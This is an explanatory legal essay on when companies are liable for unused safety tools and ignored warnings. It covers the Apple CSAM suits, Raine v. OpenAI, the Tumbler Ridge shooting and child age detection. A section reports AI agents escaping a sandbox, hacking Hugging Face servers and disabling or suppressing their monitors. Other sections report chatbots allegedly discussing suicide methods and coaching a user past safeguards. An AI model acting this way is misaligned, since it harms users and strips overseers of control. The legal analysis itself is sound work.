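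Two women known in court as Amy and Jessica, whose childhood abuse had been photographed, sued Apple on behalf of a proposed class of victims. They alleged that the images were still circulating on iCloud, and that Apple's failure to use any available detection system was a design defect. Apple's competitors were already using one such system, PhotoDNA. The women also cited internal messages as evidence that Apple knew people were likely to use its products to distribute such material.

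Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026 without permission to refile. Her ruling rested on Section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The claimants said they were challenging Apple's design, but Wise held that deciding whether to run a tool that examines and reports users' images is part of a publisher's role. She contrasted the case with one about Twitter's system for reporting abuse, which Twitter could have fixed without monitoring posts. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Apple's general knowledge of the problem made no difference.

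Wise did not decide whether Apple had been careless, and said her ruling did not depend on whether its decisions had contributed to the women's injuries. She noted that no law requires companies to look for this material. She thought lawmakers should fix the problem, although requiring companies to search would reduce the privacy of millions of people. The claimants' lawyer said they were evaluating their options, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026).

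Goldman, a law professor, thinks Wise gave privacy too little weight. He argues that scanning files before they reach encrypted storage would create a new vulnerability that criminals could exploit and governments could use to control people's behavior. If he is right, the burden of NeuralHash was far greater than the expense of running it, and the claimants might have lost under the Hand formula too. No court has made that comparison, because the immunity ended the case first.

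A chatbot company could not simply rely on this ruling, because Amy and Jessica sued over images that other people had uploaded, whereas Fernway's own software wrote the friendly reply to the man who died.

States have also begun to sue Apple. In February 2026, West Virginia's attorney general filed a consumer-protection suit alleging that Apple's business practices protect child abuse material (Sellers, 2026, *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts*). The state also objects to Apple's design decisions (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). The case was moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in July 2026. That ruling decided only where the case would be heard, so it doesn't show whether a state can succeed where Amy and Jessica failed.

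### What separates the wins from the losses

These results depend more on how directly the defendant's own product or operation caused the harm than on whether the defendant owned the technology. One World lost over a brake it had never owned, while Apple won over a lockout it had patented and a scanning system it had announced. In the cases that defendants lost, the tugs were towing the barges, the saw cut Osorio's hand, and Autopilot was steering the car, so the missing precaution would have made the defendant's own activity less dangerous. In the cases Apple won, the precaution would have restrained someone else, either a driver or a person sharing illegal images.

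A user's carelessness does not always protect a company, as the Tesla verdict shows, but it is a much stronger defense when the product merely gave the user an opportunity to do harm. A company sued because its chatbot encouraged a suicide is therefore in a position more like Tesla's, while one whose user mentions a planned attack in passing is closer to Apple's.

It also matters whether the claimant can show that the precaution would have worked. The barge owner had the captains' evidence and the example of four tugs that had avoided the storm. Osorio could point to a saw brake that people had seen working. Fernway has test results for its shelved tool, but they would show only that the tool detects messages like the dead man's. His family would also need evidence that people in his position often accept offers of help.

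Apple won all three of its cases before any court had considered how good the technology was. A judge can decide on duty or immunity at the start of a case, sometimes before the company has to hand over internal documents, whereas a jury usually decides whether a precaution was reasonable. Once a case reaches a jury, evidence that a company had a working safety tool and left it off can badly hurt its defense and may persuade jurors to add punitive damages. That risk gives companies a reason to settle their weakest cases, as Uber did, so published decisions probably make leaving safety technology unused look less risky for defendants than it is.

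### Hindsight and later improvements

After an accident, it is easy to identify a precaution that would have prevented it. A large company may have thousands of patents and unfinished projects, and a claimant's lawyer needs to find only one that would have helped. Before the accident, the company had to choose among them without knowing what would go wrong.

People also judge a risk differently once they know the outcome. In a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Kim Kamin and the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. Other participants saw similar evidence but learned that the flood had happened, and a majority of them considered the city negligent for not taking the same precautions. Jurors in a case against Fernway would know that the man had died.

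This objection is weaker when the evidence dates from before the injury. If Fernway's engineers had tested the shelved tool, estimated how many deaths it would prevent and recommended releasing it, jurors could rely on the engineers' view of the risk at the time. There may be no evidence from before the injury if the capability was latent.

Companies also worry that improving a product after an accident will be taken as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the claimant may not use that measure to prove negligence or a defective design. Without this rule, a company might delay a safety improvement until its lawsuits were over.

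If Fernway turns on the shelved tool a week after the man's death, his family cannot use that decision as proof that Fernway should have turned it on earlier. But if Fernway claims that the tool was not feasible, the judge may let them use the decision to show that it was feasible. The rule also does not cover anything Fernway did before the man died, such as finishing the tool, testing it or switching it on for only some users.

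Some states' rules give companies less protection. California excludes evidence of later improvements in negligence cases but allows it in strict product liability cases. In 2017, Apple added an iPhone setting that silences notifications while the user is driving. If the Modisettes' product liability claim had reached a California jury, they could have tried to use that setting as evidence that a safer phone was possible in 2014.

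## What do the lawsuits against AI companies say about warnings that were not acted on?

People who sue AI companies often allege that the company's software was running and had already produced a warning. In most of the cases about saws, phones and cars, by contrast, the safety technology was switched off or missing from the product. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that before September 2026 there were more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users.

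The alleged warnings differ widely. In the case of a teenager named Adam Raine, they were scores from automated software. Before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI employees reviewed the shooter's conversations themselves. California's suit over a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face, concerns warnings about OpenAI's own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI disputes much of what the claimants say in all three cases.

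### The scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. Over the following months he started writing to it about suicide, and on 11 April 2025, aged 16, he took his own life. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for negligence and selling a defective product.

The parents suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and offered to help him write a farewell note. If they can prove this, OpenAI was not a bystander, and the ordinary duty of care applies. The warnings are then evidence that the company could foresee the harm and had practical ways to prevent it.

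According to the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and image a probability score for categories such as self-harm. The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

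The 23 messages that scored above 90% are more damning than the total of 377, because 196 of the 377 scored 50% or less. If half of all messages with such high scores came from people in no danger, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 23 were false alarms would be about one in eight million. Errors on a single account aren't independent, since a novelist writing about a suicidal character could produce 23 high scores in a weekend. But 23 high scores would have been a good reason for somebody to read the messages, and that person could probably have told within minutes that Adam was writing about himself.

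The lawyers say Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April, so the software was flagging only about one in a hundred, and nobody would have noticed the pattern by sampling his messages at random. They allege that OpenAI could also analyze whole conversations for patterns such as rising distress, and that this "would have revealed textbook warning signs." This wording implies that OpenAI did not run the analysis on Adam's conversations. If so, the case involves both ignored flags and an unused capability similar to Fernway's shelved tool.

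It also matters when the software produced the scores. The lawyers allege that it scored the messages in real time, which would mean that OpenAI had a record of the danger while Adam was alive. But OpenAI also offers its moderation software to outside programmers, so anyone who has his messages could score them today. Scores produced later would show only that OpenAI could have detected the danger. The company's logs should show when the messages were scored, and the family can demand them before trial.

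The lawyers cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the software detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy." That figure is little guide to how many flags are right when the danger is rare, though it makes the failure to act look inexcusable. Suppose one message in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the software correctly classifies 99.8% of those messages and 99.8% of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 998 of the 1,000 about self-harm and 1,998 of the others, so about two flags in three would be wrong.

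The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stepped in because it already had a working way to block requests, but chose not to use it for suicide. They point out that ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about the company, because the book is under copyright, and that it once refused to make Adam an image of a public figure.

They add that from July 2022 until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that." OpenAI then instructed it to give users who discussed suicide a space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation."

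The comparison is good evidence that refusing was technically feasible, and the withdrawn rule resembles a shelved tool. The comparison is weaker evidence that refusing was the right response. Wrongly refusing to give a user a song lyric does very little harm, but a suicidal person who gets a flat refusal may stop asking anyone for help. OpenAI could defend the change on that ground, but it would still have to explain the alleged discussions of methods, because its new instructions also prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

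### The photograph that scored 0%

On the morning he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of a noose. By his family's own account, OpenAI's moderation software scored it 0% for self-harm.

OpenAI can use this in its defense. The lawyers write that the system had "every capability needed to identify a high-risk user," yet it missed about as clear an image as anyone could send. Even if OpenAI had acted on every high score, this photograph would not have triggered an alert. A jury might conclude that the software was much less capable than the 99.8% figure suggests, and that OpenAI was not withholding a reliable means of rescue.

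The score also helps the family, because a safety check that gives such a photograph the lowest possible score may itself be a design defect. If it is, the family doesn't have to prove that OpenAI had a better tool and left it unused. The software also seems to have scored the photograph without its context. The lawyers count 42 earlier discussions of hanging, as well as the hundreds of flags, and a design that took this history into account would be unlikely to have given the photograph a zero.

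The most awkward fact for OpenAI is that ChatGPT identified the object in the photograph. After Adam explained what it was for, the chatbot wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." The model could therefore detect what the moderation software had missed. This capability was latent in the sense that OpenAI had not used it in a safeguard, but it was hardly hidden, since it was shaping the conversation.

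An engineer could have instructed the model to raise an alert whenever it detected a crisis. OpenAI might reply that such alerts would have been unreliable, or that other companies weren't using them in early 2025. The family would then need an expert to testify about what was practical at the time, just as Osorio needed one to testify about saw brakes.

### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selectively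 from his chats.

The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI could redirect users to safety resources but chose not to in conversations about suicide. The referrals contradict that part of the case, but they also show that the product repeatedly detected the danger. By the fiftieth referral, a careful company might have concluded that referrals were not working. OpenAI's best argument based on the referrals is about causation, because they suggest that one more helpline number would have made no difference.

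OpenAI also acknowledged in a post on 26 August 2025, the day the parents sued, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." The lawyers treat this as an admission that the company knew about the flaw and kept it from users, and they point to the model's lower scores in tests with several rounds of conversation. But the post appeared more than four months after Adam's death, so it does not establish what OpenAI knew while he was alive. Internal test results from before April 2025 would be much stronger evidence. The lawyers allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week before it released the model. If that is right, the company may not have had such results, but its ignorance would also be harder to excuse.

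In December 2025 the court had not yet decided which of Adam's chats the public could see. OpenAI had submitted the transcripts under seal, and his family wanted only some of them kept sealed. No jury had yet considered whether the flags made OpenAI negligent.

### The decision not to call the police about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and a teacher at a school before killing herself. Bond reports that around two dozen other people were injured.

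OpenAI closed the Canadian mass shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. According to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), one suit alleges that the account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning." Employees reviewed the account and debated whether to alert the police, but OpenAI decided not to. The shooter then opened a second account, which the company says it did not discover until after the shooting.

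Altman later apologized in a letter to a local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the account. The letter confirms that OpenAI knew about the account, but Altman did not concede that the law required the company to report it.

The families of seven people who were killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in April, accusing them of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia filed its own suit later that month. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

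The claimants here have much stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew than Adam Raine's parents do. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defense is less convincing when employees have read a user's conversations and found them alarming enough to close her account. American courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to the company, so the claimants don't need to prove that software can know anything. They still have to prove how serious the danger looked in June 2025, because a company may ban someone for a violent fantasy without expecting an attack.

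### Who made the decision

The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. British Columbia also alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

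The September suits go further and blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics. One claimant, Deidre Rushlow, a teacher, alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. She alleges this "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but lack direct proof.

OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that Lehane was not involved in the decision, that the investigators report to Kwon, not Lehane, and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a report to the police.

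The dispute matters more to whether OpenAI was careless than to whether it knew about the danger, and it does not affect whether the company owed the victims a duty. If trained investigators weighed the evidence and honestly judged that it fell short, OpenAI can say that it made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If they recommended a report and an executive overruled them to avoid embarrassment, OpenAI largely loses that defense and a jury might add punitive damages. Emails and meeting notes from June 2025 could show which account is closer to the truth.

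### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits on two grounds. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. According to Weichel, OpenAI wrote in its filing that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. If the judge accepts this argument, the claimants could still sue in Canada.

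The second ground is more threatening to them. On 7 December 2026 OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police and that it was not in the position of a psychotherapist. It said a therapist's duty covers a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person," as quoted by Bot Mutiny. That description could support a fallback argument that, even if the court treated OpenAI like a therapist, the claimants would have to show that the shooter had identified her victims. The claim against the county in *Thompson* failed on that point, and a threat against a school could raise the same difficulty.

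A separate suit in California may fit the therapist's duty better. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but failed to warn the people named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She alleges that OpenAI had once deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. If the chats named her, OpenAI knew whom to warn. She would still have to persuade the court that the company's relationship with her stalker created a duty.

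The Tumbler Ridge claimants could avoid this difficulty by proving that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report in the magazine Mother Jones that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. OpenAI replies that the claimants quote her chats selectively. Bot Mutiny reports that, by the company's count, the chatbot refused more than 1,800 of her requests and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

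These numbers, like the referrals in the Raine case, are also evidence that OpenAI's software detected warning signs. If many of the refusals came from the second account, the software was repeatedly recognizing violent requests from someone the company had already banned, without connecting her to the ban. If nearly all came from the first account, they are mainly further evidence of what the reviewers could have read in June 2025.

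A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the claimants' factual allegations are true, so OpenAI's account of the chats may not matter much unless the case continues. But the judge may consider the full logs if she treats them as part of the complaints that quote them.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has so far ruled on secrecy but has not yet ruled on duty. On 3 December she refused to seal all the shooter's conversations in the court documents. To justify sealing them, OpenAI and its co-defendants had cited a Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law. Bot Mutiny reports that she found these reasons insufficient and noted that the Canadian police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. The parties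 still have to negotiate over the complete logs.

The ruling will let outsiders check some of the quotations in the complaints against a fuller record. Claimants and OpenAI both have an incentive to quote the lines that help them most from a very long history, and a few dozen alarming messages give a different impression when read alongside 1,800 refusals.

### Warnings about OpenAI's own agents

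In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Agents escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights or safety. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any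 profits it made from them.

Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. The state alleges that company officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI also reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The following month, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

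OpenAI published both reports after the break-in, so neither proves that it knew in July that its agents could tamper with monitoring. The incidents behind the October report may have happened earlier, though, and the date staff first learned of them should be in OpenAI's logs. The same is true of the 80 losses of control. If most came before July, a break-in of some kind was plainly foreseeable, but if OpenAI found most of them when it looked back through old tests, they are better evidence that it had not been watching closely.

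Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his efforts to establish this. According to Smalley, the state complains that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A company may have legitimate reasons to withhold security details from a document that could become public, but refusing to list every incident makes it hard for the state to prove what the company knew and when.

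OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had, since July, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

The first part of that reply could both help and hurt OpenAI. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But Judge Hand held in the tugboat case that an entire industry may be too slow to take a precaution, and it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that a problem was unforeseeable if every major lab knew about it.

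OpenAI also can't use its main argument from Tumbler Ridge here. It was running the agents itself, for its own purposes, so nobody has to establish a special relationship or a duty to restrain a stranger. Privacy is a much weaker excuse too, because OpenAI can watch an agent in a test without reading anyone's personal conversations.

The tampering with alerts does not fit any of Fernway's histories exactly. Fernway's staff had stopped reading a queue that was still filling up, whereas a disabled monitor produces no alerts to read. OpenAI may therefore have had no warning about a particular agent on a particular day. But if it kept running hacking tests with the same monitors after learning that agents could disable them, it was arguably reckless, because it knew of the risk and knew that it might not see the harm coming.

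### Would acting on the warnings have prevented the harm?

Anyone seeking damages has to show that a different response to the warning would probably have prevented the injury. How hard this is to show depends largely on whose behavior the court has to predict.

| Case | What OpenAI might have done | Whose response matters | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Ended the conversations or alerted a person | Adam's and his family's | His chats, and research on how people in crisis respond to help |
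| Tumbler Ridge | Told the police in June 2025 | The police's and the shooter's | Police records and the results of similar reports |
| Hugging Face | Stopped the agents | OpenAI's own staff's | Logs, and repeat tests with better monitoring |

Adam's parents are unlikely to win by arguing that ChatGPT should have offered more referrals. They have a better case that a person should have stepped in. According to Edelson PC, Adam told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave the noose where someone would find it and try to stop him, and the chatbot urged him not to leave it out. If the full transcript supports this, it is evidence that he might have accepted help and that ChatGPT made help less likely to reach him.

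OpenAI will point to the suicidal thoughts he had before he used ChatGPT. Those thoughts make it harder to say what would have happened without the chatbot, but they do not defeat the claim by themselves. Negligence law allows an injury to have several causes, and a careless driver is still liable for injuring a frail pedestrian even if the same collision would barely have hurt a healthy one. A known history of suicidal thoughts also makes the harm more foreseeable.

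The Tumbler Ridge claimants have to establish a longer chain of events. The police would have had to take a report from OpenAI seriously, then find lawful grounds to do something effective, such as removing weapons or arranging treatment, and the effect would have had to last for eight months. If, for example, the first step had an 80% chance and each of the other two had a 60% chance if the previous one succeeded, each step would be more likely than not, but the chance of all three would be about 29% (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6), below the usual standard of proof. The real probabilities would depend on what else the police knew about her, and a report that added to existing concerns could have had a much better chance.

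Informing the police may not be enough, since the officers in *Tarasoff* detained Poddar and then let him go. The claimants could instead argue that OpenAI should have caught the second account, which would be easier to prove if she used the same email address or device for both accounts. But a second ban would have prevented the attack only if ChatGPT was contributing to it. OpenAI says that after updates in fall 2025 she complained about the new versions and said she would switch to another AI model, and that her use then fell by more than 90%. If that is accurate, it weakens any claim based on what ChatGPT wrote to her in the last months, but not the claim that OpenAI should have called the police the previous June.

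Causation should be easiest to establish in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents without anyone else's cooperation. If a monitor had detected the escape early enough, staff could have ended the test. Engineers can also repeat the test with a better monitor and record how soon it raises an alert, which nobody can do with a suicide or a shooting. They would need a monitor that the agents could not disable, and many runs, because the agents won't behave identically each time.

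California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may not need such detailed proof for all of his claims. He can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices without showing that any particular person lost money or was misled. He would still have to connect OpenAI's conduct to the danger he calls a public nuisance, but he would not have to trace a particular injury to an ignored alert, as the Raine and Tumbler Ridge families may have to do.

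## When must a company act on signs that a user is a child?

A user's age is the clearest test of whether a company must use what its software can detect. Age is a fact, while judging whether a user is about to hurt someone requires a prediction that even trained professionals often get wrong. Legislatures have also decided that companies owe children some special protections, so a dispute about a child can often skip the question of duty and go straight to what the company knew. And a language model can often work out roughly how old children are from an ordinary conversation, because they write about homework, teachers and bedtimes.

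Suppose a 12-year-old named Maya signs up for Fernway's chatbot with a false birth date that makes her 19. Over a month she asks for help with sixth-grade fractions, complains that her mother takes her phone away at nine every night, and once writes "I'm 12." Nobody at Fernway reads any of this, but if an engineer used the company's model to check her chats for signs of her age, it would classify her as probably a child.

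### How well models can tell a user's age

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and three colleagues at ETH Zurich asked language models to infer eight personal attributes, including age, sex and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. Reddit's users are mostly adults, so this is only weak evidence that models can identify children.

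In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and found that the probes could identify the user's age group in artificial conversations. When they altered this internal information, the model's answers changed to suit a different kind of user. A chatbot may therefore be adjusting its replies to suit a child even if nobody has asked it to estimate the child's age.

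Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested the task of deciding whether a speaker is under 18. One difficulty is working out whom each clue describes, because someone who mentions a chemistry exam may be a pupil, a parent or an adult remembering school. The researchers built 8,328 artificial conversations in Chinese and kept 1,665 for the final test. No speaker in the test stated an age or school year, and the adults included university students and people preparing for professional exams, who can sound like schoolchildren.

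Zhang and colleagues first gave a small Google model a careful prompt and no other help. It found 88% of the minors, and 83% of the speakers it labeled as minors were minors. They then made the same model quote evidence for each conclusion, attribute it to a speaker and consult similar cases. It found 90% of the minors, and 94% of its labels were right. Fifty adult volunteers averaged 73% accuracy on 40 of the conversations, most of them difficult.

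Half the speakers in the test were minors. If only one user in ten is a minor and the model makes errors at the same rates, 1,000 users would produce roughly these results:

| Method | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 88 | 12 | 161 | 35% |
| Prompt with evidence checks | 90 | 10 | 56 | 62% |

The two methods find almost the same number of children, but if a company used the prompt alone, most of the users it restricted would be adults. Either method might do better in practice, because most adults sound less like schoolchildren than the adults in this test did. Either might also do worse, because real conversations are messier than artificial ones.

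Age is harder to judge from speech. Young children tend to talk to AI systems instead of typing, so *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on recordings of children under 13. The models put the child over 13 in between 2.5% and 42.5% of responses, depending on the model and the test. Every model that answered mistook some children aged 5 to 11 for adults, and sometimes classified the same recording as both under 13 and over 18.

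During the research, a supplier replaced one model with a successor that refused nearly every question about age. If Fernway had built its service on that model, its ability to detect a child by voice would have depended on the date of the conversation.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up.

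Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has placed users its system classifies as under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter content rules and more parental controls. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million minors.

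The figure dates from when OpenAI was preparing an erotic "Adult Mode," which it postponed in March, so the system may have improved. The figure also leaves out adults mistaken for teenagers, an error OpenAI had said it would rather make. In *Building towards age prediction*, the company promised to default to the under-18 version whenever it was not confident of someone's age.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested this in the fall. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually saying repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT began a sentence in its reply with "At 13," but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version, according to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. As with Adam Raine's photograph of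 a noose, the chatbot had detected information that a separate safety system did not act on.

OpenAI replied that the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some added protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version (Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*). This reply has some merit, since the test lasted only a week and the testers' habits may have looked adult even though their messages did not. A single "I'm 13" could also come from a novelist, or from a child who has borrowed a parent's account. But two weeks is a long wait for a child in crisis, and such explanations are much less plausible when hundreds of messages from one account all point the same way.

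The company's own description may cause it more trouble. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises to move users automatically if the system estimates that they are under 18 "or they state their age is between 13 and 17." OpenAI may have meant the age a user gives at sign-up, but a parent could easily take it to include a child who tells the chatbot she is 13. In a suit over misleading claims, a court would consider how ordinary readers understood the sentence.

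Recognizing a teenager helps only if the teen version is safer. Common Sense's testers found that the teen version refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teens to talk to a trusted adult. However, for prompts that the group's clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 23% of responses, down from 33% before the launch. OpenAI disputes the group's methods and told Fried that its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources for users under 18. If Common Sense is right, a family whose child OpenAI mistook for an adult might struggle to prove that the correct classification would have prevented the harm.

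### What the law counts as knowing a user's age

Many laws that protect children online, including some about companion chatbots, apply only if the company knows that a user is a child. They differ over what counts as knowing.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law that protects children under 13, sets the strictest American standard. A service aimed at children must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting their personal information. A general service such as Fernway's needs that consent only if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting information from a child. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, has long advised that general services do not have to investigate their users' ages.

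Under this standard Fernway can probably keep collecting Maya's data until an employee learns how old she is, though the words "I'm 12" in her chat history make this less certain. In 2019 the video app Musical.ly paid $5.7 million to settle an FTC case based partly on ages that children had given in their profiles. But the FTC also cited thousands of complaints that Musical.ly's staff had received from parents. Nobody has complained about Maya, and her age appears in one line of a long private conversation. Adam Raine's case would be different because his parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. But he was 16, too old for COPPA to cover him.

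OpenAI's age prediction would not establish whether COPPA applies either, even when it is confident, because it estimates whether a user is under 18 and the law covers only children under 13. COPPA also does not protect 13-year-olds, the age Common Sense's testers pretended to be.

Florida argues that OpenAI already has actual knowledge. In its June 2026 suit, the state points out that the free version of ChatGPT had no age verification, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also alleges that tens of thousands of users in the state are under 13. But the lack of age verification is a reason to think OpenAI did not know who those children were. The estimate of their number is general knowledge, like eBay's awareness that many of its Tiffany listings were fake. Florida would have a stronger case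 if it had account reviews or support emails in which staff came across particular children.

Florida's facts would fit a "should have known" standard better, and some members of Congress have tried to introduce one. In 2024, the US Senate passed a bill known as COPPA 2.0 as part of a larger package, but the bill did not become law that year. It would have extended the protections to teenagers under 17 and covered knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," judged by what a reasonable and prudent person would have known.

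Maya's messages would be strong evidence under that test. The bill would not have required companies to verify ages or collect age information they were not already collecting. Fernway already had her messages, so the dispute would be over whether a reasonable company would have run its model on them.

California has taken a different approach with AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in October 2025 and effective in January 2027. Whoever sets up a phone or computer for a child enters the child's age or birth date. The operating system or app store then tells each app, on request, which of four age groups the user belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The law treats a developer that receives this signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age group, even if the developer deliberately disregards the signal. A developer can therefore be held to know what an unread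 signal contains, while case law leaves in doubt whether a company knows what is in records it hasn't read.

The signal depends on the age someone entered into the device. If Maya set up her own phone and lied about her age, Fernway would receive a signal that she is an adult. But if a developer has "clear and convincing" internal evidence that the signal is wrong, AB 1043 requires it to rely on that evidence instead. A month of sixth-grade homework and a plain statement of her age might meet that test, but a slightly raised score from an age classifier would not. It is less clear whether Fernway "has" such evidence when it is scattered through messages that nobody has analyzed. If courts decide that it does, the law would come close to requiring developers to use a latent capability.

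Checking a user's age could itself violate COPPA, because the check could collect a child's personal information before a parent had agreed. In February 2026 the FTC said in a policy statement that it would not enforce COPPA against general services for collecting information solely to determine a user's age, as long as they met conditions such as protecting the information and deleting it promptly. This removes one excuse for not checking, but it does not protect a company that finds a child under 13 and carries on as before, because the company then has actual knowledge that the user is a child.

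British law depends much less on what a company knows. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a service may conclude that children cannot access it only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps them out. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, have had to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from it. Asking users to state their age does not qualify. However, Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites, and the version it passed did not clearly cover a chatbot that shows each user only its own replies.

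Britain's data protection regulator also has a children's code, under which companies can either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or apply the code's protections to everyone. Fernway could not excuse itself under either British regime by saying that Maya had entered a false birth date and nobody had read her messages.

### The states' claims about children's data

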